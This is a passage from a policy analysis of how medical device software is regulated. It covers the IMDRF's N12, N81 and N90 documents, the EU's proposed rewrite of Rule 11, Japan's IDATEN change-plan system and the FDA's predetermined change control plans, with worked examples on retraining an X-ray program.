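Solaiman thinks the 2022 guidance is probably not binding itself, but it refers to binding requirements in Saudi device law, and it is unclear how penalties would work. A text that the SFDA adopted only as "considerations" thus became part of what manufacturers must deal with when they apply for approval. The Asia-Pacific medical technology association APACMed (2025) reports that many countries adopt or adapt the IMDRF's frameworks, and it still uses N12 to explain which healthcare software counts as a medical device.

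### The attempt at repair

In 2022 the working group started meeting again, with the FDA and Health Canada as co-chairs. It surveyed its members about changes to the existing documents and then met every two weeks. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) Update* (2023) lists the coarseness of the N12 grid and N10's treatment of where software runs as future opportunities for improvement. The group was instead working on a new document about how to describe software and its risks.

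This document was N81. In March 2024, *IMDRF* (Al-Faruque, 2024) quoted the FDA's MiRa Jacobs, who was presenting the draft, as saying that the last ten years had "probably really tested these documents". Jacobs called the draft a bridge toward a better shared system of risk categories. The accompanying slides, *SaMD Working Group Update* (Jacobs, 2024), said that N81 would not replace N12 and listed a new risk framework as a possible later project.

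EFPIA's *IMDRF SaMD WG Comment Form* (2024), the European drug industry's response to the draft, reported "widespread confusion" about whether N81 replaced N12. EFPIA asked the group to keep the N12 categories and proposed a sentence stating that N81 was not a replacement. The final version contains nearly the same sentence. EFPIA also pointed out that N12 does not cover software that learns, and asked how a program's ability to learn should affect its category.

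IMDRF published the final version of N81, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*, in January 2025, eight months later than planned. N81 covers all medical device software, whether or not it is part of a machine, which avoids the problem with the N10 definition without amending that definition. It lists features that a maker should consider when describing a program, including how independently the program acts, how well users can understand its reasoning, who controls its learning, and whether an update applies to one patient, one clinic or a whole country. Because there is no agreed way to calculate the chance that software will fail, IMDRF suggests assuming that it will and estimating the harm from there.

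N81 can describe differences that the N12 grid misses. Suppose one version of the X-ray program changes only when its maker sends out an update, and another retrains itself in each hospital. N12 puts both in category III. Under N81, the first has learning that the manufacturer controls, and the second is self-learning, with changes specific to each site. But N81 does not put the second version in a higher category, or in any category, so EFPIA's question about learning still has no answer in the form of a category. The group wrote that regulators have different philosophies and legal obligations, that rigid categories might not be possible or useful everywhere, and that it was not prescribing a single "correct" category for any device.

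N12 is still the IMDRF's current text on risk categories, though it has never been law. The working group's stated goal, on the IMDRF page *Software as a Medical Device*, is to refine the four documents "as needed".

### The rewriting of Rule 11

The EU, by contrast, is rewriting its version. European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025), dated 16 December, would amend the device regulation, including Rule 11. Under the proposed rule, medical software is in class I unless one of these applies:

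- Class III: the output is for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb: the output is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa: the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives clinical management in a serious situation, or it informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

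The columns of the N12 grid, which the EU left out in 2017, are now in the text of the rule. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, said that one aim was to match the IMDRF's categories, and found it "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words" (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

Experts disagree about what the new words do. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) expects some software to move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. COCIR argues that class I would be practically empty. The proposed clauses overlap, and where several apply to a device, the EU's general rule is that the strictest one wins. The disagreement probably depends on whether phrases such as "in a non-serious situation" cover all software for that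 situation or only software that treats or diagnoses:

| Situation and use | N12 category | Current EU guidance | Proposal, if the phrases cover only treatment and diagnosis | Proposal, if they cover all software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, treats or diagnoses | IV | III | III | III |
| Critical, drives | III | IIb | IIb | III |
| Critical, informs | II | IIa | IIa | III |
| Serious, treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIb | IIb |
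| Serious, drives | II | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Serious, informs | I | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious, treats or diagnoses | II | IIa | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious, drives | I | IIa | I | IIa |
| Non-serious, informs | I | IIa | I | IIa |

The last column assumes that the program meets the proposal's conditions on the risk of harm. Read narrowly, the proposal reproduces the current guidance and exempts two boxes from outside assessment. Read broadly, it would move some software to a higher class, including the X-ray program, which would go from class IIb to class III. The narrower reading is much closer to the Commission's stated aim of keeping software out of unnecessarily high classes, but a notified body would have to apply the proposal's wording.

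COCIR also objects to the distinction between driving and informing. Under the current guidance, the distinction rarely affects whether a notified body is involved, since both kinds of software need one. Under the proposal it could, and a manufacturer might write "informs" in its description to get a lower class. COCIR would prefer the class to depend on whether a health professional oversees the output, an idea it takes partly from N81. Its version would put the X-ray program in class IIa if a radiologist checks the results. COCIR's members sell imaging software and would benefit from lower classes, but its point about wording is fair.

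The proposal is not law yet. The latest progress report by the member states' governments is dated 5 June (EPR, *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*, 2026). The governments welcome the proposal but have more work to do before they can agree on a common position (Council of the EU, 2026). Ireland, which was about to start chairing their meetings, promised to move quickly (Paquiry, *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*).

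### Lock-in or satisfaction

N12 shows some signs of lock-in. The working group listed the grid's coarseness as something to improve, but the document that came out of more than two years of meetings leaves the grid unchanged.

Some users of N12 do seem to like it, though. EFPIA asked for the categories to stay. The Commission's choice is stronger evidence, because replacing a rule's basis is easiest when the legislator is already rewriting the rule. According to COCIR, the Commission's own staff had suggested aligning with N81, yet the proposal follows N12. The Commission knew about N81, since Alkhayat belongs to the group that wrote it. However, the Commission was not entirely free to choose, because since 2019 European manufacturers had been using the annex that maps N12 to EU classes, and a different grid would have made their earlier work less useful.

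N12's survival falls short of lock-in mainly because there is no better rule to replace it. N12 sorts software into categories, while N81 lists questions to consider, which a legislator that needs four classes cannot copy. COCIR turned part of N81 into categories, but no group of regulators has agreed to them. N12 has survived mostly because it has no agreed successor and because a voluntary text is easy to work around. The EU could ignore the N10 definition without permission, and Saudi Arabia could add its own requirements.

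Rule 11 is closer to real lock-in. Manufacturers complained about it for years, and the Commission came to agree that the classification of software needed to change. But only the EU's legislature can amend the regulation that contains the rule, so in the meantime the member states' committee could only adjust the guidance. The committee's June 2025 revision kept the mapping to N12.

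## 2017 to 2020: Japan and the United States design ways to approve changes in advance

The IMDRF's software documents left each country to decide which updates to a program need a new approval. Most countries already had rules for changes to devices, but their authors had in mind products that change rarely. In Japan, the maker of an approved device had two change categories to deal with. For a "minor change" it only had to notify the authorities. For a "partial change", which is the heavier category despite its name, it had to apply and wait for approval. Ota, Tachibana and colleagues (2020), in *A Concept for a Japanese Regulatory Framework for Emerging Medical Devices*, list the health ministry's four criteria, any one of which makes an application necessary:

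- The change increases a foreseeable risk to patients.
- The change creates a new risk.
- The effect of the change on safety or efficacy is unclear.
- The change to the device's structure or working principle could turn it into a different device.

Retraining will often meet the criterion about unclear effects, because a maker usually cannot tell how a retrained program behaves before testing it. Ota and colleagues concluded that makers of most devices that keep changing would have to apply for approval constantly.

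American makers faced much the same difficulty. Under the FDA's guidance on software changes, a maker may need a new submission if a change significantly affects the device's performance, even for the better. The maker of the X-ray program would probably have to file if retraining helped the program find many more collapsed lungs. In its discussion paper of April 2019, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, the FDA expected many changes to AI devices to involve retraining on new data and to need review under the existing rules.

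### A method from drug regulation

Drug regulators already had a way to approve changes in advance, which they used for manufacturing. A company that buys new equipment or alters a test method changes the conditions under which the regulator approved its drug. The FDA's draft guidance *Comparability Protocols* (2003) describes four reporting categories for such changes. If a change has substantial potential to harm the product's quality, the company needs approval before shipping the changed product. If the potential is moderate, the company must notify the FDA either 30 days before shipping or by the day it ships, depending on the change. It can report minimal changes in its annual report.

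Before making a change, a company can submit a comparability protocol, a detailed plan that names the change, the tests the company will run and the results that will count as acceptable. If the FDA approves the protocol, it can move the change to a lower category, typically by one step. For example, a company might want to extend a tablet's shelf life from two years to three. In its protocol, it might commit to testing stored tablets at 36 months for strength and impurities, with a limit for each. If the tablets pass, the company extends the shelf life and reports the change in the lower category. If they fail, it can drop the idea or apply for approval in the usual way.

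The FDA recommended against using protocols when a plan was vague or when a company could judge a change's effects only with new data on safety or efficacy. It noted that companies had used protocols for many years for simple purposes such as extending shelf life, and that better testing methods had made protocols practical for more complicated changes.

The EU introduced the same tool in 2010 as the "post-approval change management protocol", according to EMA's *Questions and answers on post approval change management protocols (PACMP)*. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and companies write common guidelines, included it in its Q12 guideline, completed in November 2019. By then, the American and European regulators had each tried the tool for drugs. ICH described two steps. The regulator first approves the protocol, including a comparison of the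 product before and after the change. The company then runs the tests and reports the results in the agreed category. FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022) treats the American and ICH terms as synonyms.

Japanese officials used the drug term for their device system when they presented it in English. The origin of the American approach is less clear. In its 2019 paper, the FDA cited as precedent certain gene-sequencing tests whose modification plans it had reviewed, and did not mention drug protocols. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) reported that the FDA had already begun asking applicants to include protocols for later changes to their algorithms.

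### Japan's system

An expert committee of Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews devices for the health ministry, reported on AI devices in December 2017. Tokyo Foundation's *Delivering on the Promise of Medical AI* (2022) calls this one of the first reports of its kind. A ministry committee discussed a new framework in 2018, the government sent a bill to parliament in March 2019, and parliament passed it that November. The ministry set out the procedure in its *Handling Application for Confirming Change Plans for Medical Devices* (2020), dated 31 August, and the system came into force in September 2020. It is usually known as IDATEN, short for "Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice".

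The ministry's detailed advice is in MHLW's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) on the Application for Confirmation of Change Plans* (2023). For the X-ray program, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The maker asks the PMDA whether its planned changes are eligible. A maker that has already filed several plans can skip this step.
2. The maker applies for confirmation of a change plan, either alongside its application for the device or later. The plan includes a table that sets the current approved text beside the new text for each change. It also includes the test protocol and performance targets. Because the program uses AI, the maker adds its procedures for choosing new training data and controlling performance.
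3. The PMDA reviews the plan and confirms it. The confirmation has no expiry date.
4. The maker retrains the program and runs the tests.
5. If the results meet the targets, the maker notifies the PMDA at least 30 days before the change. If it hears nothing in that time, it can go ahead.

A plan can cover several changes, so the maker might list four retrainings and notify the PMDA of each one. If the target is to flag at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs and the third version flags 91.8 percent, in principle the maker cannot use the notification for that version and has to submit an ordinary application. The ministry wants targets clear enough that nobody has to discuss whether a result meets them.

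The ministry adapted the GHTF's common file format, the STED, for the plan, which let Japanese makers keep the headings they already knew. The section that normally summarizes test results describes the planned tests instead.

A maker cannot use the system to change a device's intended use or its place in clinical practice, for instance from flagging suspicious X-rays to diagnosing them. If a change needs new clinical data, the PMDA can confirm the plan, but the maker still has to apply for approval afterwards, and the PMDA then checks whether the change follows the plan. The system covers slightly more than ICH Q12, which excludes changes that need new clinical data. In *Regulatory Updates on Medical Devices in Japan*, a PMDA presentation to an IMDRF forum, Kusakabe (2021) added that any change in performance must be an improvement and that the maker has to manage the change.

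IDATEN is open to ordinary hardware as well as AI, and the first applications were for hardware changes that involved no machine learning. Sasaki (2022), in *Overview of Japanese Medical Device Regulations*, counted two applications by December 2021. Kaneka wanted to add types and sizes of an electrode catheter, and Johnson & Johnson wanted to add parts with a different jaw shape to a bipolar device.

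### The American proposal

The FDA's 2019 paper was legally much more tentative. The agency described it as a request for early comments, said it was not even draft guidance, and warned that it might need new powers from Congress to carry it out fully. The proposal covered only AI software that needs FDA review before sale.

The FDA sorted changes to such software into three types. Performance changes, such as those from retraining, make a program more accurate without altering its inputs or intended use. Input changes let it use new data, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine or oxygen readings alongside heart rate. Changes to intended use include a new group of patients or a stronger claim about what the output means. The FDA used the IMDRF's N12 grid to describe this last type, so moving from "drives clinical management" to "diagnoses" would be a change to intended use.

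The maker's predetermined change control plan would have two parts. The "pre-specifications" list what the maker intends to change, and together they mark out a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The "algorithm change protocol" describes how the maker will make the changes safely. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the maker collects and labels new data, and how it keeps test data separate from training data.
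- **Retraining:** what the retraining is for, which parts of the algorithm may change, and what triggers a full evaluation.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical methods and targets, and how often the maker will test a new version.
- **Update procedures:** how the maker tests and distributes an update, tells users about it, and decides whether everyone gets the same version.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care program that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The pre-specifications list two changes: making performance consistent across groups of patients, and reducing false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

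Suppose the approved version catches 90 of 100 emergencies in a test and raises 50 false alarms (the FDA gave no figures). The maker retrains it as the protocol describes and tests it on separate data, where it catches 90 emergencies and raises 35 false alarms. The maker updates the label, informs users and releases the new version without further FDA review.

In another version of this example, retraining reduces neither the misses nor the false alarms, but it lets the program sound the alarm 15 minutes before the patient becomes unstable, with the same accuracy. The maker would like to advertise this. It could help patients more than fewer errors would, but the plan did not list it, and the planned tests measured detection, not prediction. The FDA might therefore have to review a new plan before the maker could make the change. How freely the maker can update the program thus depends on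 how well it guessed, before approval, what retraining would achieve.

The FDA expected makers to report periodically on their updates and to monitor performance in real use. According to JD Supra (2019), the agency received over a hundred comments, many urging it to clarify its expectations and to work with groups already writing industry standards.

According to the Tokyo Foundation, the FDA first authorized "adaptive" software under the new approach in February 2020, seven months before Japan's system came into force. That seems to conflict with Healthcare Dive's report that AI devices on the American market were still locked at the end of 2024. The FDA had probably accepted a plan for the maker to update the software later, not a program that learns by itself in use.

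### The two designs side by side

| | Japan's IDATEN | FDA's 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status at the end of 2020 | Law in force | Discussion paper |
| Products | Approved devices of any kind | AI software that needs FDA review |
| Content of the plan | Approved text before and after each change | A region of allowed changes, and a method for making them |
| Change to intended use | Outside the system | Possible in some cases |
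| Before a planned change | Notice 30 days ahead | No notice, but the maker keeps records |

The difference over intended use is clearest in another of the FDA's examples, a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspect images up the radiologist's queue. Under the maker's plan, once the program reaches a set accuracy, it will also alert nurses directly. The FDA classed this as a change to intended use but would let the maker go ahead without a new review, because the plan included both the change and its test. Under IDATEN, the nurse alert would probably count as a change in the device's clinical position and need an ordinary application. The maker could not add pneumonia detection this way under either system.

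A Japanese reviewer knows fairly precisely what the product will be after the change, and mostly has to judge whether the target is high enough. An American reviewer would have the harder job of judging whether the maker's method can be trusted across a range of outcomes. But the American design suits retraining better, because a maker can describe how it will retrain a program much more easily than it can describe the result.

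### Why few AI makers used IDATEN

*A Study of Reviews of Software as a Medical Device*, published in English in January 2026, gives some idea of how IDATEN worked for AI. It comes from the Japan Federation of Medical Devices Associations (JFMDA), the industry's umbrella body. In October 2022, JFMDA set up a working group of companies, which discussed AI reviews with PMDA staff. The group found that four of its member companies had used IDATEN.

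Members did see advantages. A maker could set its release date in advance and make several changes in steps, and it avoided the usual inspection of its test data. Members found the system most useful for repeated, similar changes whose scope the maker knew before testing.

An IDATEN plan requires developers to describe the finished change at the start, which suits a new size of catheter better than a new version of an AI program. Many members agreed that IDATEN might not suit very novel technology. Developers want to keep adding improvements until the last moment, and with little experience of the technology, they could not be sure that the tests would turn out as planned. They found it easier to finish the work and then file an ordinary application for a partial change. Some thought this was also faster, because IDATEN required a face-to-face consultation first. If the maker altered something,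 it also had to amend the confirmed plan.

The PMDA replied that it does not always need full details of the product after the change, and might accept a plan if both sides could agree on the general concept. It advised makers to ask about individual cases. The ministry was noticeably stricter in its 2023 Q&A, where it answered that a maker could not put explanatory text in the "after" column if it did not yet know the exact wording. A cautious company would presumably follow the ministry's written answer.

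Members also proposed a simpler solution, in which the approval would cover a range of performance and a maker could retrain the program within that range without any procedure. The PMDA answered that the maker would then have to show at the start that the device was safe and effective across the whole range. Under the existing rules, each retraining needed either an ordinary application or an IDATEN notification, because the approval describes the training data.

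The study gives little evidence of how common these views are. It counted four IDATEN users in one working group, not in all of Japan, and the group did not report how many members could have used IDATEN but chose not to. The group's opening survey had 17 respondents and asked which topics to discuss, not how well IDATEN worked. The group also gave no review times, so the claim that ordinary applications are faster rests on members' impressions. JFMDA's members would benefit from lighter rules, but their main complaint follows directly from IDATEN's design. The companies that filed the first two plans, both for hardware, could easily describe the finished product.

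The working group also asked about programs that learn separately in each hospital. PMDA staff relayed an expert group's view that such programs might not qualify as a single product and might not be compatible with the current law. IDATEN therefore covers only adaptive software whose updates the maker controls.

### Why the first law was not the model

Japan's parliament acted in 2019, and Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over change plans only in 2022, but the IMDRF's 2026 text adopted the American plan and its name. In Arthur's model, being one adopter ahead improves a rule's chances only modestly, and Japan's choice might have counted for less abroad for several reasons.

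Language is the most obvious explanation, but only a partial one. Japanese officials described the system in English to the IMDRF forum in March 2021, and Ota and colleagues had outlined the idea in an English-language journal a year earlier. Foreign regulators could easily have known that IDATEN existed, but they would have had more trouble finding out how to run it, since Sasaki's slides from January 2022 list the practical questions and answers as "Japanese only". The FDA's examples and its draft contents for a change protocol were available in English from the first day.

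Makers had a reason to care about the FDA's version first because the American market was large. Schneider (2021), in *Convergence*, reported a PMDA official's explanation that devices had typically won approval in Europe and the United States before reaching Japan. A maker with a change plan would then often have written it for the FDA, and other regulators would save the maker work by accepting something similar. In 2020, however, very few makers had American plans, so the market can only have had this effect through what companies expected.

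Japan had helped found both the GHTF and the IMDRF, but the FDA had led the IMDRF's work on software. The FDA also worked closely with a few other regulators. The Tokyo Foundation notes that in October 2021 the FDA published ten principles for machine learning in devices with Health Canada and Britain's MHRA. In Japan, according to the foundation, outside academics drafted the early recommendations, the ministry had little capacity to plan policy in this field, and companies had very little say. The FDA held an open consultation with 18 numbered questions, so many companies had already argued over its text before any other regulator considered copying it. *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech* (Zhou and Gattinger, 2024) observes that much of the policy discussion takes an American and European perspective, and attributes this to those places being further along with AI.

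The FDA's plan was also somewhat easier to fit into other countries' laws. IDATEN is a procedure for amending the entries in a Japanese approval, and parts of it would be of no use to a country whose approvals do not describe training data. The FDA's plan had parts specific to the United States, including a link to a pilot program for certifying whole companies, but a regulator could drop these and keep the two-part plan. The FDA also described changes of use in terms of the N12 grid, which other regulators already knew. Japan, however, had used the STED format and an approach familiar to drug regulators in the EU and the United States, so familiarity alone does not explain why IDATEN did not spread more.

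Ease of use can hardly have been decisive at first, because nobody had enough experience with either design to compare them. JFMDA's findings came out years after regulators had begun to follow the FDA. The shortage of Japanese cases may have mattered more than the complaints. In 2021, a foreign official looking for an approved plan to retrain an AI program would have found only plans for a catheter and a surgical instrument in Japan, while the FDA's paper described several hypothetical AI products in detail.

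The FDA's leading role in drafting and the attraction of the American market seem the strongest of these reasons, since Japan matched or beat the FDA on timing, membership and use of common formats. The comparison with Japan cannot show which of the two mattered more, because the FDA had both advantages. Regulators did not wait for evidence that the American design worked. Saudi Arabia's 2022 AI guidance, for example, still referred to the 2019 discussion paper.

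## 2021 to 2026: the American change plan becomes the international text

In 2019, the FDA's change plan was only a proposal in a discussion paper. By August 2026, Congress had written the plan into American law and the IMDRF had published an international text based on it. Health Canada and Britain's MHRA worked with the FDA on much of what came in between.

### Ten principles and a law

In October 2021, the three regulators published ten principles for good machine learning practice in medical devices. Under the tenth, which Baumhardt (2023) quotes in full in *Are Predetermined Change Control Plans on the road to Global Harmonization?*, makers should be able to monitor a model in real use. If they keep retraining it, they should guard against overfitting (matching the training data so closely that the model does worse on new patients), unintended bias, and a decline in performance, for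 instance because hospitals have started to send different kinds of images. The principle does not cover when a retrained model needs a new approval.

On 29 December 2022, Congress added section 515C to American device law. It lets the FDA accept a plan for later changes to a device, which the maker can then carry out without a new application. The device must be safe and effective without those changes. A device that reached the market through a 510(k) notification must also remain substantially equivalent to its "predicate", the older device that the maker compared it with. The FDA can require a plan to include labeling, performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended. The law covers devices in general, not only software. It confirmed existing practice, as Al-Faruque reported that the FDA had already let some makers include such plans in their applications.

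Section 515C also limits which version of a device other companies can use as a predicate, the benchmark for clearing a similar product. Suppose the FDA cleared the X-ray program for collapsed lungs in 2023, and the maker has since retrained it four times under its plan. A rival that wants to clear a similar program has to compare it with the 2023 version, because the FDA never reviewed the retrained versions one by one. A retrained version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

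### The draft and the joint principles of 2023

In April 2023, the FDA published draft guidance on what a plan should contain. The draft applied only to devices that use machine learning, according to Innolitics' *2023 FDA Draft Guidance* (2023), a transcript by a software consultancy. The FDA renamed the two parts of its 2019 plan and added a third. The "pre-specifications" became the description of modifications, and the "algorithm change protocol" became the modification protocol, with the same four components. The new part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The FDA did not yet require a separate section for it and let makers put it in the protocol.

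Six months later, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published five principles for change plans. In *Government groups team up on change control guiding principles*, McCarty (2023) wrote that the three had "once again sidestepped the usual mechanisms" of international cooperation. The American version, the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, links the new principles to the tenth principle from 2021. It describes a plan as covering certain planned modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impacts, which are the three parts of the FDA's draft. The regulators wrote that countries might implement plans differently and that they wanted to encourage international harmonization.

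The principles cover much less than the draft did. Baumhardt, who advises device companies, noted that the FDA's draft included recommendations on data management, retraining and update procedures that the joint text lacked. Companies were finding it hard to fit the draft's recommendations into their own procedures for design changes. The three regulators were thus promoting the plan internationally before companies had much experience with it, which is closer to setting an agenda than to learning from results.

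### The final guidance

The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024. According to King & Spalding's *FDA publishes final predetermined change control plan guidance*, it is largely consistent with the draft. The regulatory affairs society RAPS (2024) reported that the FDA had widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general and added a section on version control. The wider scope may matter little so far, since most of the plans the FDA had reviewed were for machine learning devices.

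FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the description of modifications list a limited number of specific changes, with a reason for each. The maker should state whether people or software will carry out each change, how often it expects to update the device, and whether every customer will get the same version. A table can link each change to the methods in the protocol, so that a reviewer can see which test supports it.

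The final guidance also names kinds of change that may be suitable for a plan:

- **Performance:** for example, retraining that makes the program more accurate on the same kind of input.
- **Inputs and compatibility:** for example, accepting images from another make of scanner.
- **Use within the approved population:** for example, a version for a group of patients for whom the maker did not have enough data at first.

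The FDA was more open to changes of use in 2019, when it would have let its example program for misplaced feeding tubes start alerting nurses directly. The 2024 guidance has an example with the same kind of program, but the planned changes are higher sensitivity and compatibility with more X-ray machines. All changes in a plan must stay within the device's intended use, because the FDA thinks it would be hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe and effective for a new one. The FDA still allows limited changes to the "indications for use", such as naming an additional device that works with the product. Ruling out new intended uses brought the American plan closer to Japan's IDATEN system, which had excluded them from the start.

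In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, discusses risks including bias, and explains how its tests keep the device safe. It also considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

A maker will probably need a new submission before making a significant change that its plan does not list or skipping a step in the protocol. The FDA says that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that violate federal law, and the agency may respond with a seizure or an injunction. A maker that decides not to make a planned change, or that files an ordinary application for it, has not departed from the plan. If the FDA and the maker cannot resolve problems with the plan during review, the maker can withdraw it and still get the device authorized.

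The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The agency's summary in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three parts.

### An update under the plan

The FDA's examples use letters in place of numbers, so here is an illustrative case with numbers. The maker of the X-ray program plans to retrain it every three months. After each retraining, it will run the new version on 500 X-rays of patients known to have a collapsed lung. The new version passes if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that it detects, is at least 87 percent. With *p* as the measured sensitivity and *n* as the number of cases, a common approximation for that lower bound is

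*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If the new version detects 460 of the 500 cases, its sensitivity is 92 percent and the bound is 0.92 − 0.024, or about 89.6 percent. The maker can update the label, inform users, record the change in its quality system and release the new version without asking the FDA.

| Detected | Measured sensitivity | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 of 500 | 92.0% | 89.6% | Passes |
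| 449 of 500 | 89.8% | 87.1% | Passes |
| 448 of 500 | 89.6% | 86.9% | Fails |
| 92 of 100 | 92.0% | 86.7% | Fails |

The last row shows why the plan has to set the number of test cases as well as the target. The program's measured sensitivity is the same in the first and last rows, but the 100 cases in the last row are too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 87 percent.

The maker also needs a limit on false alarms, since a program that flagged every X-ray would have perfect sensitivity. The FDA covers this by asking for tests of features that retraining might affect even though the maker does not mean to change them.

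The maker should also compare each new version with both the original and the one before it. If the plan had instead allowed each update to lose up to two percentage points against the previous version, the program could have gone from 92 percent to 90.5, then 89, then 87.5. Every update would have passed, but the program would have ended up 4.5 points worse than the version the FDA reviewed.

If a version fails, the maker has to record the failure and keep the old version in use. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Without this rule, a maker could keep testing until a version passed by chance. A program whose true sensitivity was exactly 87 percent would have roughly a 3 percent chance of passing one such test, but more than a 25 percent chance of passing at least one of ten tests on fresh sets of X-rays.

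The maker proposes the 87 percent minimum, and the FDA decides whether it is good enough. Another regulator could accept the rest of the plan but insist on 90 percent. The version that detected 460 cases would then pass in the United States and fail in the other country.

### The IMDRF takes over the texts

The IMDRF took up both of the joint texts. In 2025, it published N88, its own guiding principles for good machine learning practice, which has the same subject and name as the 2021 list. Work on N90, its document on change plans, began at a meeting in Seattle in September 2024, when the FDA was chairing the forum. *IMDRF plans new PCCP guideline, adds new affiliates* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the forum assigned the document to its software working group at that meeting and approved a draft a year later in Japan.

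The three regulators that wrote the joint principles also lead IMDRF's software and AI groups. According to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026), the FDA and Health Canada chair the software group, and the FDA and the MHRA chair the AI group. The software group also includes Argentina, Australia, Brazil, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and two industry associations. China helped write the forum's first software definitions in 2013 but is not listed as a member of the software group.

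The September 2025 draft has five principles with practically the same headings as those of 2023, but the joint text is missing from the draft's list of references. The IMDRF added it to the final version, which came out on 6 August 2026. The principles compare as follows:

| Principle | FDA, Health Canada and MHRA, 2023 | IMDRF, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Focused and bounded | Specific changes within the intended use, with a way to stop or reverse a change that fails | Same limit on intended use, with enough detail to ensure continued safety |
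| Risk-based | Risk management from first design to use, for single and combined changes | Risk management within the maker's existing framework |
| Evidence-based | Evidence over the device's whole life, from methods that suit the risk | Evidence over the device's whole life, to show that benefits outweigh risks |
| Transparent | Clear information for users and other stakeholders | Clear information for intended users, and enough for regulators to decide |
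| Life-cycle perspective | Views of all stakeholders, and a response to safety concerns | Input from intended users, and new data as they become available |

The IMDRF dropped most of the bullet points under the 2023 principles, but some of their content reappears later in N90, where it describes the parts of the plan. It also narrowed "stakeholders" to intended users in two places, so groups such as patients' organizations have a less obvious role.

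N90's plan has nearly the same structure as the American one:

| FDA, 2019 | FDA, 2024 | IMDRF, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-specifications | Description of modifications | Description of changes |
| Algorithm change protocol: data, retraining, evaluation, updates | Modification protocol: data, retraining, evaluation, updates | Change plan: evaluation, updates |
| None | Impact assessment | Impact assessment |

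The FDA and IMDRF impact assessments match almost point by point. Both include a comparison with the unchanged device, the benefits and risks of each change, how testing maintains safety, how the changes affect one another, and their total effect. The main structural difference is that the IMDRF's change plan has no separate component for retraining and mentions data practices only as part of evaluation. This makes sense for a text that also covers software that isn't trained, but it gives makers of AI programs less advice than the FDA does.

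### What the IMDRF changed

N90 covers all medical device software, while the FDA's 2024 guidance covers only AI. A company could use an N90 plan for a program that calculates insulin doses from a fixed formula.

The IMDRF also lets each country decide which types of change a plan may include, because countries already differ on which changes need a new approval. A plan is only useful for changes that would otherwise need approval, so the maker of the X-ray program might need a plan for retraining in one country and not in another. The IMDRF has agreed on a documentation format for change plans but not on categories of change, much as the GHTF did with its common technical file.

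The text allows for local adaptations, meaning updates that differ between hospitals or patients. The FDA's 2024 guidance already covered them in almost the same words. The final N90 adds that the maker can describe how it will control and monitor such updates and how it will work with local health institutions. A footnote warns that some countries may not allow changes for a single institution or patient. Japan may be one of them, because its experts thought that a program that learns separately in each hospital might not count as a single product.

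The IMDRF is more cautious on several other points than a national regulator would be. It does not set requirements, and it notes that some countries may not accept change plans at all. It acknowledges that plans complicate reliance, but says only that countries with reliance systems will need to consider them. A regulator such as Brazil's would still have to decide for itself whether a retrained program is the one the FDA approved.

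The IMDRF's case for change plans rests on reasoning more than on data. It expects patients to get improved software sooner and regulators to receive fewer applications, but it gives no figures and cites no study of how existing plans have worked. It openly acknowledges that a plan makes the original application longer to prepare and harder to review, and that some regulators have to finish their review within a fixed time whether or not there is a plan. For makers worried about a late launch, it suggests leaving the plan out of the first application and submitting it with the first later change.

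### The consultation and the dispute over scope

The IMDRF (2025) consultation on the draft ran until 8 December and received 143 comments from only 10 stakeholders. Respondents raised the possible use of plans for a wider range of products, the approval of changes to a plan, and further benefits and challenges. There may have been few respondents because companies had already argued over the basic design in the FDA's 2019 consultation.

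The group added a passage to its main chapter explaining that a maker who revises an approved plan will probably need the regulator's approval again, although some countries may allow minor revisions without it. The final version is also stricter about pass criteria. The draft only required the maker to set them in advance, while the final text requires them to be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The 87 percent rule for the X-ray program would meet the first two conditions, but the maker would still have to explain why 87 percent is enough for patients.

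Elsewhere the group softened its language, changing the elements of a plan from things that makers "should consider" in the IMDRF draft to things they "may consider" in the final version.

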